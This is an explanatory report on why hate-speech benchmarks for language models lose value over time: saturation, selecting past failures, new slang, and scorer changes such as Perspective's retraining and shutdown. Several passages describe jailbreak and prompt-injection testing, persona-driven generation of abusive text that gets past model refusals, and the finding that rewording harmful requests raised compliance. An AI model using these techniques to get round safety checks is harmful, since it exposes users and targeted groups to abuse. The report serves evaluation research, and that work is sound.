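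OpenAI trained and tested models on the same material for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. On its test of such attacks through connected apps, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.561 and its successor, GPT-5.2 Instant, scored 0.992, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) explains that the test comes from data used for training, so it does not measure how well a model resists new attacks. By September 2026, OpenAI had dropped the test because recent models had saturated it.

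### How OpenAI replaced its standard set

OpenAI used to report how its models answered a standard set of requests for disallowed content, including hate. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the safety report that accompanied the model, described this set as "relatively saturated". Recent models passed almost all of it, and OpenAI said that the results were no longer useful for detecting small changes in safety and that it would soon stop publishing them.

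Its replacement, Production Benchmarks, had first appeared a little earlier with ChatGPT agent. It consists of conversations modelled on real use of OpenAI's products. Like the standard set, it covers several languages, but its conversations run over many turns. LLM judges check whether the model's final answer breaks the relevant policy, and the score is the share of answers that comply.

The harder set soon showed a difference between GPT-4o and its successor, gpt-5-main, the fast version of GPT-5. The newer model did significantly worse on threatening hate. OpenAI noted that o4-mini, a small earlier model, performed similarly, with a score of 0.724, which means that more than a quarter of its conversations ended in a disallowed answer. On non-violent hate, gpt-5-main also scored lower than GPT-4o, but OpenAI attributed that to noise.

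The same document has a table on jailbreaks, prompts that try to get round a model's refusals. In the category that includes hate, gpt-5-main scored 0.978 and GPT-4o 0.981. On this table alone, the two models look equally safe and close to perfect. OpenAI built the test by inserting requests from the standard set into known jailbreaks, so it reused requests that models had already learned to handle, which helps to explain the contrast. The category also mixes hate with abuse and disinformation, so its score could understate a weakness in threatening hate. In March 2026, OpenAI replaced this test too, with attackers that adjust their strategy over a whole conversation.

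The Production Benchmarks have stayed in use. In May 2026, OpenAI merged hate and harassment into one category and published scores on it for four successive fast models:

| Model | Score on hate | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.923 | 7.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 0.852 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 0.904 | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.827 | 17.3% |

The failure rate nearly doubled from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI found no statistically significant difference. It used McNemar's test, which compares two models conversation by conversation and counts only the conversations on which they disagree. If OpenAI scored each conversation once and applied the usual 5% threshold, the new set must have fewer than about 200 conversations for a change of this size to miss significance. The set is hard enough for models to differ on, but too small to show whether a near doubling of failures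 is real.

In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on the Production Benchmarks using a new metric, the "safe completion rate", which covers the model's actions as well as its words.

### Why past failures do not give a rate

OpenAI picked test conversations that earlier models had handled badly, so the 17.3% failure rate does not show how often ChatGPT gives hateful answers to hateful requests in general. In a separate estimate for ordinary traffic, OpenAI expected less than 0.05% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs to break its harassment policy.

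Nobody can convert such a score into a rate of harmful answers. Suppose a model gives harmful answers in 500 of a million conversations. Its developer collects those 500 as a benchmark, and the next model fails on 75 of them, or 15%. Those 75 failures are only 0.0075% of the original million, but the next model may also fail in some of the other 999,500 conversations, which the benchmark leaves out. Its true rate could therefore be lower or higher than its predecessor's, and could even exceed 15%.

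Selecting past failures also favours newer models in comparisons. If two models fail equally often but on different conversations, a set built from the first model's failures will make the second look much safer. OpenAI acknowledges a similar effect in its fixed jailbreak test for GPT-6 Astra. It expected older models to do worse because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat past GPT models.

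Chance adds to this bias. Suppose a model gives a bad answer 20% of the time in each of a group of borderline conversations. If the developer keeps only the conversations that went wrong and runs the same model on them again, it will pass about 80%, and most of its failures will appear to be fixed even though the model hasn't changed. It is fairer to compare two models released after the set was complete, since neither model's failures were used to build it.

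### Rounds of adversarial writing

Researchers can renew a test by collecting failures from real use or by paying people to provoke them. On Dynabench, a web platform that Kiela and colleagues presented in 2021, writers try to produce texts that a model will mislabel, and they see at once how it labels each one. If the model is wrong, other people check the example, and it joins the dataset. The researchers then train a new model on the enlarged dataset, and the writers try to fool that one.

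Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues applied the method to hate speech detectors in *Learning from the Worst* (2021). Over four rounds, trained annotators produced about 40,000 texts, roughly 15,000 of them small edits of other entries. Models trained on data from the later rounds were harder to fool and did better on HateCheck, a test the annotators had not written. These results do not show how well such models handle language that appears years later.

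Akhtar and colleagues name Dynabench as a design that can resist saturation, because its test data keep changing. But in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2023), Shirali, Abebe and Hardt proved that when data collection and training alternate, performance improves at first but can stall after only three rounds.

The early gains follow from the assumption that training always produces a model that is wrong on at most a small share ε of whatever mixture of texts it learns from. The first model learns from ordinary texts, so it is wrong on at most ε of them. The second learns from a mixture that is half ordinary texts and half texts that fooled the first model. It is wrong on at most ε of the mixture, which means at most 2ε of either half. Since at most ε of ordinary texts fool the first model, and the second is wrong on at most 2ε of those, both models are wrong on at most ε × 2ε = 2ε² of ordinary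 texts.

A third model learns from equal parts of ordinary texts, texts that fooled the first model and texts that fooled the second. It is wrong on at most 3ε of each part. If the three models vote, the majority is wrong only where at least two of them are, which gives a bound of

2ε² + 3ε² + 6ε² = 11ε²

If ε is 2%, the upper bound on the error falls from 2% to 0.44%. Each further round adds another group of errors to the mixture, which weakens the guarantee for each group. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt show that more rounds of the same kind do not necessarily bring further progress.

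Wrong labels make this worse, which is serious for hate speech because raters often disagree about it. If a detector is wrong on 1% of texts and the human labels are independently wrong on 2%, about two-thirds of the detector's apparent errors are mistakes in the labels, and the next round would train on them. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt also studied a nested design, which combines several sequences of rounds. It guarantees more progress but is much more complicated to run.

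The theorem concerns models that learn from the rounds. A tester who keeps the new texts out of training can go on using them as long as they still fool some models. But these texts have the same bias as OpenAI's collected failures, because the writers aimed them at one model.

### Private and refreshed sets

Akhtar and colleagues found that private benchmarks, whose prompts are kept secret to prevent contamination, were about as saturated as public ones. They suggest that secrecy stops helping once developers know what kind of question a test contains. The evidence is thin, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks they examined were private.

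Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues pointed out a request for dating-app tips in a set of "harmful" prompts, which they could do only because the set had been published. One compromise is to publish a sample of the prompts with the rules for writing the rest, and to let an independent group inspect the whole set.

Regularly replacing questions does not guarantee that a benchmark will separate models either. LiveBench, a general test that is updated to avoid contamination, has a saturation index of 0.99. Its top models scored only about 79%, which left room to improve, so this is a case of stagnation. New questions can prevent contamination from inflating scores without making the test better at ranking the leading models. To improve ranking, Akhtar and colleagues recommend larger sets and harder items. They also found that benchmarks written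 by experts resisted saturation better than others of a similar age.

### Generated content

Human writers are slow, and the work exposes them to hateful material. Language models can produce new test texts in any quantity, but they often refuse, and when they comply they tend to repeat the same stereotypes. In *Beyond Static Benchmarks*, Lee, Shin and colleagues (2026) tried to get more variety by having the model play a different character each time.

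Each persona has two parts, a stable profile and a harmful strategy. The profile includes a short biography, interests, areas of knowledge and a usual comment length. GPT-4o writes it from a real Reddit discussion and a random selection of forums that the persona supposedly visits. The strategy, with its description and examples, comes from one of two earlier datasets. One supplied six trolling strategies, and the other, CADD, supplied four categories of abuse. The program pairs a profile with a strategy at random, shows a language model a discussion thread, and has the model write a comment in character. Lee and colleagues generated 3,000 comments with each of three models.

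Two LLM judges first checked whether the comments were harmful. They labelled about 97% of them harmful, compared with about 90% when the writer had no persona. Five people then rated 100 comments, half trolling and half deliberately harmless. They were right 88.8% of the time individually and 96% by majority vote.

Next, they ran four detectors on the comments: Perspective, OpenAI's moderation tool and two versions of Meta's LlamaGuard. With the abuse categories from CADD, the detectors caught 31% of the generated comments on average, compared with 63% of the texts in CADD itself. Perspective's rate fell from 90% to 66%, and LlamaGuard 2's from 44% to below 1%. They used a threshold of 0.2, which flags more text than the usual 0.5, so the detectors would have missed at least as many comments at the usual setting.

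With the trolling strategies, the average was only 13.5%, but this figure is harder to interpret because trolling is much broader than hate speech. One example that Lee and colleagues gave the writer is a comment dismissing a video game as "vaporware", which a hate speech detector should let through. The CADD result is better evidence of missed abuse, though it also covers more than hate.

The personas made the comments more varied. When Llama 3.1 generated comments using trolling as the strategy, adding personas increased their vocabulary from about 4,000 to 6,800 words. On one measure of how varied the texts were in meaning, the generated set scored higher than all eight older datasets in the comparison, and on another it roughly matched the best of them.

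The method draws its strategies from a fixed list, so it cannot anticipate a new form of abuse, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. They also published the generated comments, which can now leak into training data like any other benchmark. The procedure remains useful because a tester can run it again with new discussions and a newer writer. But a different writer produces a different test, and that writer may share the blind spots of the models it helps to examine.

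Lee and colleagues tested detectors on single comments. OpenAI has introduced a related method for chatbots, in which a simulated user talks with the model and responds to what it writes. The versions in OpenAI's 2026 system cards cover mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm. A version for hate would need to simulate someone who, for example, starts with jokes about a group and gradually asks for something worse.

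### Keeping old and new results comparable

With all of these methods, new results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. If a model fails on 4% of last year's prompts and its successor fails on 10% of this year's, nobody can tell whether the successor is worse or the prompts are harder. For a regulator or developer who wants to follow a trend, this is the main argument for leaving a benchmark unchanged.

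The simplest remedy is to run the old model on the new prompts. OpenAI did this when it merged the hate and harassment categories, publishing scores for four models on the new category. This works only if the old model is still available and unchanged, and OpenAI may have updated its older models since launch.

When the old model is no longer available, testers can use a method from school examinations and keep some of the old prompts, called anchor items, in the new set. The new model's results on the anchor items show how it compares with the old model, and its results on the other prompts show how hard those prompts are.

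Suppose last year's model is no longer available, but its answers to 200 anchor prompts are on file:

| | Last year's model | This year's model |
|---|---|---|
| 200 anchor prompts | 12 failures (6%) | 6 failures (3%) |
| 500 new prompts | not tested | 50 failures (10%) |

The new model is probably safer than the old one, even though it failed on 10% of the new prompts and the old model's failure rate was only 6%. The new prompts are harder, and on the 200 anchor prompts given to both models, the new model failed half as often. To estimate how the old model would have done on the new prompts, one can compare odds, the number of failures divided by the number of passes. On the anchors, the old model's odds of failure were 12/188 and the new model's were 6/194, a ratio of about 2.06. On the new prompts, the new model's odds were 50/450, or 0.111. Multiplying by 2.06 gives estimated odds of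 0.229 for the old model, or a failure rate of about 19%.

This conclusion is only probable because the link rests on just 18 failures. Treating the two sets of anchor results as independent gives a 95% interval of about 8% to 38% for the old model's rate on the new prompts, which includes the new model's 10%. Comparing the answers prompt by prompt would narrow the interval if the two models tend to fail on the same anchors.

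The calculation also assumes that the ratio of odds is the same for old and new prompts. Training the new model on the anchors would violate this assumption, making its 3% too low and the estimate of 19% for its predecessor too high. Anchors therefore need to stay private even when the rest of the set is public.

The anchors also have to be prompts that models still fail. If both models pass all 200, the anchors provide no estimate of the ratio, so a saturated set can no longer be linked to the next one. It is safer to replace perhaps a third of the prompts at each renewal, while models still fail some of the rest. But each link adds uncertainty. After four renewals with equally uncertain and independent links, the standard error of the comparison between the first set and the last, measured in log-odds, is twice that of a single link.

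## Hateful language that changes after the test is written

A prompt set starts to go out of date as soon as it is finished, because the prompts stay the same while people invent new insults, drop old ones and find new ways round filters. A test can therefore stop reflecting current hate speech even if no model has trained on its prompts or scored near the maximum.

### Kinds of change

The simplest change is a new expression. In February 2024, a Chinese television gala gave rise to "spring mountain philosophy", a label for people who scheme at the expense of a group. *New Terms, New Toxicity* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects 974 Chinese terms with a toxic use. Many look harmless, such as "country girl", which people use to stigmatise feminists.

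An old word can also gain a hateful meaning. "Gammon" used to mean only ham, and is now also a British political insult. In *HALTT*, Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026) point out that such words usually keep their old sense. "Snowflake" still refers to the weather and "ratchet" to a tool, so a filter that blocks these words will also block harmless sentences. Their lexicon has only 19 such words, chosen from over 21,000 candidates, partly because each word also had to appear in American newspapers printed before 1965.

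A term can become more or less offensive while its meaning stays the same. Some terms for Asian people became more offensive during the coronavirus pandemic, while a slur can become less offensive when a group reclaims it and uses it with pride or affection. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested eight language models and moderation systems on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the affected communities had labelled the posts as reclaimed or derogatory. Agreement with the majority label, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. WildGuard, an open moderation model, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Some of the disagreement is unavoidable, because the annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, while WildGuard saw only the text.

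When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a Google moderation model, that reclaimed language does not break its policy, its F1 on reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the model also became more lenient towards derogatory posts, so the instruction helped less than the higher F1 suggests.

Coded terms hide the target or the insult from outsiders. In Chinese, "failed art student" can refer to Hitler. A whole sentence can also be coded, as in a Persian tweet asking clerics what colour of rope they prefer, meaning that they should hang. In *ParsHate*, a collection of 10,000 Persian tweets, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) classed only 7% of the hateful tweets as implicit in this way, but these made up about 31% of the hateful tweets that their best detector missed.

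### Earlier findings on detectors

Researchers first studied the effect of time on detectors. They trained a detector on older posts, tested it on newer ones, and compared the result with the result from a random split of the same collection. *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (Jin, Mu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a standard detector's macro F1 was 16.9 points lower on the later part of a Twitter collection spanning 33 months. For a collection spanning ten days, it was 0.5 points lower.

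Much of the larger loss came from a change of topic. Many of the later abusive tweets were about contestants on an Australian cooking show, whose names hardly appeared in the older tweets. The loss was only 0.7 points on a Chinese collection of sexist posts, even though it spanned eight years.

The share of hateful posts in the training data also affects detectors' accuracy. In *A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024), detectors gained 5.2% in accuracy on average when their training data included tweets from the test period. The gain shrank to 3.1% when the training sets with and without those tweets had the same share of hateful tweets.

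### The two Hatevolution experiments

In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model's rank on fixed benchmarks predicts how well it handles changing language. They tested 20 models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, several small open models, Perspective and OpenAI's moderation tool. Four others were versions of one detector, RoBERTa, trained on successive rounds of texts written to fool it.

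The first experiment used 3,000 English Reddit posts from a Singaporean dataset, dated 2017 to 2022. The metric is the average of the yearly scores:

time-sensitive macro F1 = (F1₁ + F1₂ + … + F1_*T*) / *T*

Here *T* is the number of years, which is six, and each F1 is the macro F1 for one year, averaged over hateful and non-hateful posts. GPT-4o had the highest result, 0.71. Because the metric is an average, a model that gets worse every year can score the same as a steady one, so the yearly figures matter more. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.76 in 2017 to 0.60 in 2022, and most of the other models declined similarly.

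The second experiment used 341 pairs of sentences. The second sentence in each pair replaces one word with a new word of the same meaning, such as "doomscrolling", so the correct label should stay the same. If ŷ(*s*) is the model's label for sentence *s*, then:

label flip rate = (number of pairs where ŷ(*s*₁) ≠ ŷ(*s*₂)) / (number of pairs)

GPT-4o changed its label in 9.4% of pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. Perspective changed its label in only 2.9% and had the best macro F1, 0.71. Di Bonaventura and colleagues also counted how often a model stopped answering in the required form once the new word appeared, and found that GPT-4o never did.

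A low flip rate can be misleading. Of the four models that never changed a label, three gave every sentence the same label, and the fourth, a DeepSeek model, failed to answer in the required form for about 98% of the sentences with new words. The scores also show that few of the sentences were hateful. OpenAI's moderation tool labelled every sentence non-hateful and got a macro F1 of 0.484, which fits about 21 hateful sentences in 341. Most of the new words were not hateful either. The experiment therefore mainly tests whether unfamiliar words change how a model labels harmless text, and hardly tests whether the model recognises a new slur. It also does not compare the new words with familiar synonyms, which might flip some labels too.

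### Did GPT-4o get worse at recognising hate?

F1 on hateful posts depends on how common those posts are. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 30% of the others. If 50 of 100 posts are hateful, it catches 40, misses 10 and wrongly flags 15 others, for an F1 of 0.76. If only 30 are hateful, it catches 24, misses 6 and wrongly flags 21 others, and its F1 falls to 0.64 even though the detector's 80% and 30% rates haven't changed.

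The paper does not list the yearly share of hateful posts, but it can be estimated from the scores of one of the weakest models. FLAN-T5-small, a small open model from Google, never correctly identified a hateful post. If it labeled every post non-hateful, its precision on that label is the share *q* of non-hateful posts, and its recall is 1. Its F1 on non-hateful posts is then 2*q*/(1 + *q*), so *q* = F1/(2 − F1). The estimates below use this formula.

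| Year | Estimated share of hateful posts | GPT-4o, F1 on hateful posts | GPT-4o, F1 on other posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50% | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 2018 | 38% | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| 2019 | 33% | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 2020 | 32% | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 2021 | 30% | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| 2022 | 29% | 0.60 | 0.74 |

GPT-4o's score on hateful posts falls as their share falls. Its two F1 scores imply that it caught about 80% of the hateful posts in both 2017 and 2022, while its false alarm rate rose from about 30% to 36%. Chance could explain that increase, because the 2017 scores are consistent with a sample of only about 120 posts.

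The same calculation undermines the paper's own example, mT0-large, a multilingual open model. It caught a little under half of the hateful posts in both years, even though its F1 on those posts fell from 0.50 to 0.38. A falling F1 therefore cannot confirm Di Bonaventura and colleagues' suggestion that such models rely on older meanings and fail to recognise newer ones.

Another problem is that the models were instructed to call each post "respectful" or "toxic", while the correct labels were "hateful" and "non-hateful". A model therefore loses points when it correctly calls a rude but non-hateful post toxic.

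### Do rankings on fixed benchmarks carry over?

Di Bonaventura and colleagues compared the rankings from their two experiments with those on four fixed benchmarks:

- **HateCheck** has 29 separate tests, each aimed at a particular skill or weakness. Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, explains that its makers based them on earlier research and interviews with civil society groups. Some of its sentences differ only in the group they mention.
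- **HateXplain** labels posts and their targets, and marks the words that justify each label.
- **The Implicit Hate Corpus** covers hostility expressed without slurs, and sorts it into types.
- **Dynabench** supplies texts that people wrote to fool a detector.

They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two tests rank the models identically, 0 if the rankings are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks and *n* the number of models, the formula without ties is:

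ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Seven of the eight published correlations are negative, and the paper concludes that fixed benchmarks are an unreliable guide over time. But all eight 90% confidence intervals include zero. Even taken at face value, the results don't show that fixed rankings carry over or that they reverse.

A more serious problem is that the published correlations do not follow from the published scores. The table compares the published correlations with those calculated by ranking the 20 models on the macro F1 scores in the paper.

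| Fixed benchmark | Reddit posts: published (90% interval) | Reddit posts: from the scores | New words: published (90% interval) | New words: from the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck | −0.27 (−0.59 to 0.13) | 0.70 | −0.07 (−0.44 to 0.32) | 0.66 |
| Dynabench | −0.15 (−0.50 to 0.24) | 0.70 | −0.31 (−0.61 to 0.08) | 0.65 |
| HateXplain | −0.25 (−0.58 to 0.14) | 0.75 | −0.19 (−0.53 to 0.21) | 0.68 |
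| Implicit Hate Corpus | −0.28 (−0.60 to 0.11) | 0.66 | 0.19 (−0.20 to 0.53) | 0.57 |

For HateCheck and the Reddit posts, the squared differences in rank add up to 396, so ρ = 1 − 2,376/7,980 = 0.70. The paper's method gives a 90% interval of 0.44 to 0.85, and the other seven recalculated intervals also exclude zero. Four of the five lowest-ranked models on HateCheck are also among the five lowest on the Reddit posts, so the agreement is visible without any statistics. The paper does not explain the difference.

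But the high correlations depend heavily on models that hardly work. Of the five lowest-ranked models on the Reddit posts, four almost never recognised hate, and the fifth, the DeepSeek model, rarely answered in the required form on these posts or the other tests. Without these five, the correlation between HateCheck and the Reddit posts drops to 0.36, and the correlations for the other three benchmarks are between 0.33 and 0.47. Removing the weakest models tends to lower such correlations anyway, and 15 models are too few for a precise estimate. Still, a fixed benchmark seems much better at identifying useless detectors than at ranking usable ones.

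Most of the remaining disagreement with HateCheck comes from three of the RoBERTa detectors, those trained on the second, third and fourth adversarial rounds. If these are left out as well, the correlation rises to 0.77. Their macro F1 scores show why:

| Training | HateCheck | Reddit posts, 2017–2022 | Sentences with new words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Up to round 2 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
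| Up to round 3 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Up to round 4 | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

Three more rounds raised the detector's HateCheck score by 32 points but did not improve its performance on the Reddit posts. This is the study's best evidence against relying on a fixed benchmark, and it does not depend on the faulty correlations. Anyone choosing a detector by its HateCheck score would have picked the fourth version, even though it was no better on these posts.

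Time may not be the reason, because the Reddit posts also come from a different platform and country than the benchmark texts, and different people labelled them. All four benchmarks date from 2021, so only the posts from 2022 are clearly newer. GPT-4o's training data extend to October 2023, later than any of the posts, so the experiment provides little evidence about how a model handles language that appeared after its training. GPT-4o is also now several generations old.

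### Newer models and other languages

The closest recent counterpart to the Reddit experiment is *ParsHate*, which has 1,000 Persian tweets for each year from 2013 to 2022. Without extra training, GPT-5 scored an F1 of 59.9 out of 100 on the 2013 tweets and 90.6 on the 2022 tweets, with a dip to 69.7 in 2021. Its scores mostly rose over time, while GPT-4o's scores on the Reddit posts fell.

In both datasets, however, the score varied with the share of hateful posts. In ParsHate, 31% of the 10,000 tweets are hateful. The earliest year supplies 5.9% of those hateful tweets and the peak year 15.6%, so about 18% of the tweets from the earliest year are hateful, compared with 48% from the peak year. The early tweets also had a more varied vocabulary, which may have made them harder to classify. Researchers cannot isolate the effect of changing language with either dataset unless they hold the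 share of hateful posts constant or report recall and false alarms separately.

Cui and colleagues offer clearer evidence because they tested models separately on new terms and on ordinary toxic language. On ordinary Chinese texts, GPT-4o was right 93.2% of the time and Google's newer Gemini 3 Flash 91.8%. Of the sentences that used toxic new terms, Gemini detected 91.8%, GPT-4o 55.8% and Perspective only 5.9%. A test without new terms would have made GPT-4o and Gemini look about equally good.

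The collection also includes terms for sexual content and crime, not just hate speech. The toxic test cases came from a lexicon for which a language model wrote example sentences, so real posts may be easier or harder. Neither point readily explains why two models that do equally well on ordinary texts differ by 36 points on new terms. A more likely reason is that the newer model had seen more recent text.

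Letting a model look up terms can partly solve this problem. Cui and colleagues trained a small model to search the web when it met a suspicious term. It detected 92.9% of the toxic sentences, compared with 87.6% for a version trained without search. For terms that the original model had not known, the figures were 94.1% and 85.2%. The method works only once people have explained a term online, so the newest coded terms may still go undetected.

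Context also helps, but only partly. *KoAGE* (2026) tested models on new Korean words in general, not just hateful ones. Commercial models could define 34.7% of the words that appeared before the end of their training data and 11.1% of those that appeared later. Adding one example sentence raised the score by about 20 percentage points but still left two-thirds of the later words undefined. A model's stated cutoff date is also a poor guide to which words it can define, since the models defined only 13–30% of the words from their own cutoff year.

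### From recognising hate to writing it

These studies all test whether a model recognises hateful language, not how often it writes it. As language changes, outdated prompts and an outdated scorer could each distort a measurement of harmful output.

There is good evidence that people now use hateful terms that older prompt sets lack. If models handle requests containing these terms worse than requests containing familiar ones, the old prompts make a model look safer than it is. None of these studies tests whether models do handle them worse. The nearest evidence is Golchin and Wetter's experiment, in which models complied far more often after openly sinister words were removed from harmful requests. This shows that wording matters, but the rewritten prompts used inconspicuous language rather than new slang. A direct test would give a model the same hateful request in old and new terms and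 compare the failure rates.

The evidence is better for the scorer. Cui and colleagues show that a detector can miss nearly all toxic uses of new terms while still catching much ordinary toxic language. If a chatbot used one of these terms in a toxic way, the scorer would probably count the answer as harmless. The scorer is also likely to count harmless answers as harmful, because the systems Chance and Chang tested often treated reclaimed slurs as abuse.

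Less is known about how often chatbots write new hateful terms. A model is unlikely to produce a term unprompted if the term was not in its training data. But a user can supply the term and its meaning, and the model can then use it in a joke or a story. Newer models are also trained on more recent slang, so the risk grows when a developer tests each new model with the same scorer.

Suppose a scorer catches 80% of hateful answers in familiar language but only 6% of those that use new terms. If a fifth of a model's hateful answers use new terms, the scorer catches about 65% of the total. Ignoring false alarms, the measured failure rate would be about a third too low, compared with a fifth if all the answers used familiar language. The test would also miss nearly all the abuse aimed at the group that the new terms target.

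## Scorers that change, err or disappear

A scorer that misses new forms of abuse needs retraining, but retraining changes the results of every test that uses it, even when the prompts and the models' answers stay the same. The effect can be large, as with Perspective API, which its developer, Jigsaw, retrained often and is now about to switch off.

### How retraining changed old results

In 2020, Perspective classed 21,744 of the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts as toxic. When Pozzobon and colleagues sent it the same prompts in February 2023, it classed only 11,676 as toxic. They report a fall of 49%, though their counts give 46%. Scores for the full sentences changed even more. Each quarter of the scale originally contained 25,000 sentences, but by 2023 the top quarter contained 5,228 and the bottom quarter 48,600.

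Some of these changes were plainly corrections. The older version had given 0.87 to a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, and 0.78 to "Are you developing an IoT product". The newer version gave them 0.01 and 0.02. Another 232 prompts went from non-toxic to toxic, and those with the largest increases contained swearwords that the older version had missed. These examples are the most extreme cases, so they do not show that the newer version was right about all of the roughly 10,000 prompts it reclassified as harmless. Even when a new version is more accurate, its results cannot be compared with those from the old one.

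Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the stored continuations of the 37 models in HELM, which was only about six months old. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models. OpenAI's text-curie-001 changed the most, falling from 10.7% to 9.0% and moving from 35th place to 23rd. Text-davinci-002 stayed at 10.1% but dropped three places because other models had moved past it. The ranks exaggerate the effect somewhat, since a dozen places in that part of the table cover less than two percentage points. The most recently added models did not change, because HELM had scored them with the current version of the scorer. The older models had been at a disadvantage only because HELM had tested them earlier.

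Researchers made a similar mistake when they copied scores from earlier papers. The paper introducing UDDIA, a method for making language models less toxic, took the results of rival methods from a 2021 paper. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's texts a few months after it was published, the method's expected maximum toxicity fell from 0.332 to 0.236. They also rescored the rivals, which made UDDIA look more toxic relative to them than it had in the original comparison.

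Researchers need to rescore the prompts as well as the continuations, because they usually report results for toxic and non-toxic prompts separately. If they keep the prompt labels from 2020, the toxic group includes about 10,000 prompts that the newer version classes as harmless, and these tend to draw milder continuations. When Pozzobon and colleagues updated the prompt labels too, the models' toxicity scores rose again, especially on the toxic prompts.

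### Errors that a stable version would also make

Freezing Perspective in 2020 would have kept its results comparable but would not have removed their systematic errors. Hartmann and colleagues collected 241 papers that use or study the service, and found that some studied hate speech or the safety of language models but measured general toxicity without mentioning the difference. Perspective also returned a score for "identity attack", which is closer to hate speech. Such a mismatch can produce large errors. In a study Hartmann and colleagues cite on incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress, Perspective's F1 score against human labels never exceeded 0.33, whichever threshold the researchers chose.

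Thresholds varied between studies, and many papers did not report them. Hartmann and colleagues mention 0.7 as a common choice, while RealToxicityPrompts uses 0.5. In the rescored data from 2023, about 25% of the sentences in RealToxicityPrompts scored at least 0.5, but only 5% scored at least 0.75. Two studies of the same texts with the same version of Perspective could therefore report rates that differ by a factor of five.

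Perspective scores each text without information about the speaker or the preceding text. It often labels counterspeech (arguments against hate) as hateful. It also scores only the first 501 characters, a limit missing from its published documentation. This did not matter for the short continuations in RealToxicityPrompts, but a chatbot's answer can run to several paragraphs, and a tester who submits it whole gets no score for anything after the first few sentences.

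Words that name a group can raise a Perspective score by themselves. In Jigsaw's own early tests, Perspective rated "I am a gay man" as toxic. Later studies found that it also flagged African-American English and reclaimed slurs too often, while it missed much of the hate against marginalised groups. One insult scored 0.10 in Hindi and 0.97 in English. Outsiders cannot trace the causes, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data. Jigsaw did publish the error with identity words, and Hartmann and colleagues point out that critics know more about Perspective's faults than about those of its closed competitors. In tests on real posts, Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still beat academic models.

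These errors are harder to see when developers use the same tool at several stages. Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter the text on which language models train. If it wrongly flags harmless sentences about gay people, the filter removes them, and the model learns less about how people write on the subject. Other researchers used its scores to label training data for new detectors, or to teach models to avoid toxic text. When Perspective then grades the model, the model gets a better grade if it avoids harmless sentences about gay people. Only a human reader or a scorer with different errors would reveal the problem.

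### The end of Perspective

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as Perspective's last day of service. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool. It stopped taking new usage requests after February 2026 and offers no direct help with migration. From January 2027, nobody will be able to score a new model with Perspective to compare it with earlier ones, or check an old score by repeating the request.

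To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. They published identifiers and scores without the texts, so users must find each text in its original dataset, and some posts from social platforms may no longer be available. Developers of a replacement can run it on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's. The archive cannot show how Perspective would have scored answers from future models.

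Hartmann and colleagues also set out ten requirements for a successor. The five technical ones are:

- Every result names a fixed version of the tool, which others can still use years later.
- The documentation states what the tool measures and where that notion stops applying.
- The tool takes in the context, including the speaker and the target, and reports when this information is missing.
- The score reflects how far people agree about a text, instead of the model's confidence.
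- The developers test and report each language separately.

The other five concern who runs the tool. It should be open source and independent of the companies whose models it measures. Outsiders should be able to inspect its weights, training data and labelling rules. Affected communities should help define toxicity, and independent auditors should publish the faults they find and the repairs. Several institutions should share the funding so that the service can continue if one of them leaves.

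Some of these aims conflict. Scoring in context requires holding more personal data about speakers and targets, as Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge, and they have not estimated what such a service would cost. In their view, no existing detector combines fixed versions with a clearly stated notion of harm. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and so inherits Jigsaw's definition of toxicity. OpenAI's free moderation tool runs under a name that always points to the latest version, so the model behind it can change, as Perspective's did. Llama Guard and ShieldGemma have downloadable weights and take their definition of harm from a written policy, but testers often record that policy less carefully than the model's version.

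### Classifiers that read a model's internal state

Some detectors use a language model's representation of a text instead of the text itself. The representation is a long list of numbers, and a small classifier can learn which representations belong to toxic texts. This takes little extra computation because the language model has already produced the representation, but it ties the classifier to one version of that model, since an update can change the numbers for the same text.

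Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated such updates in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They used two small Qwen models from Alibaba to produce representations of news-site comments, trained a classifier on these representations, and then added noise to those of the test comments. The classifier's ROC-AUC, the chance that it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one, fell from at least 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors, so a developer who monitored only confidence could miss the failure.

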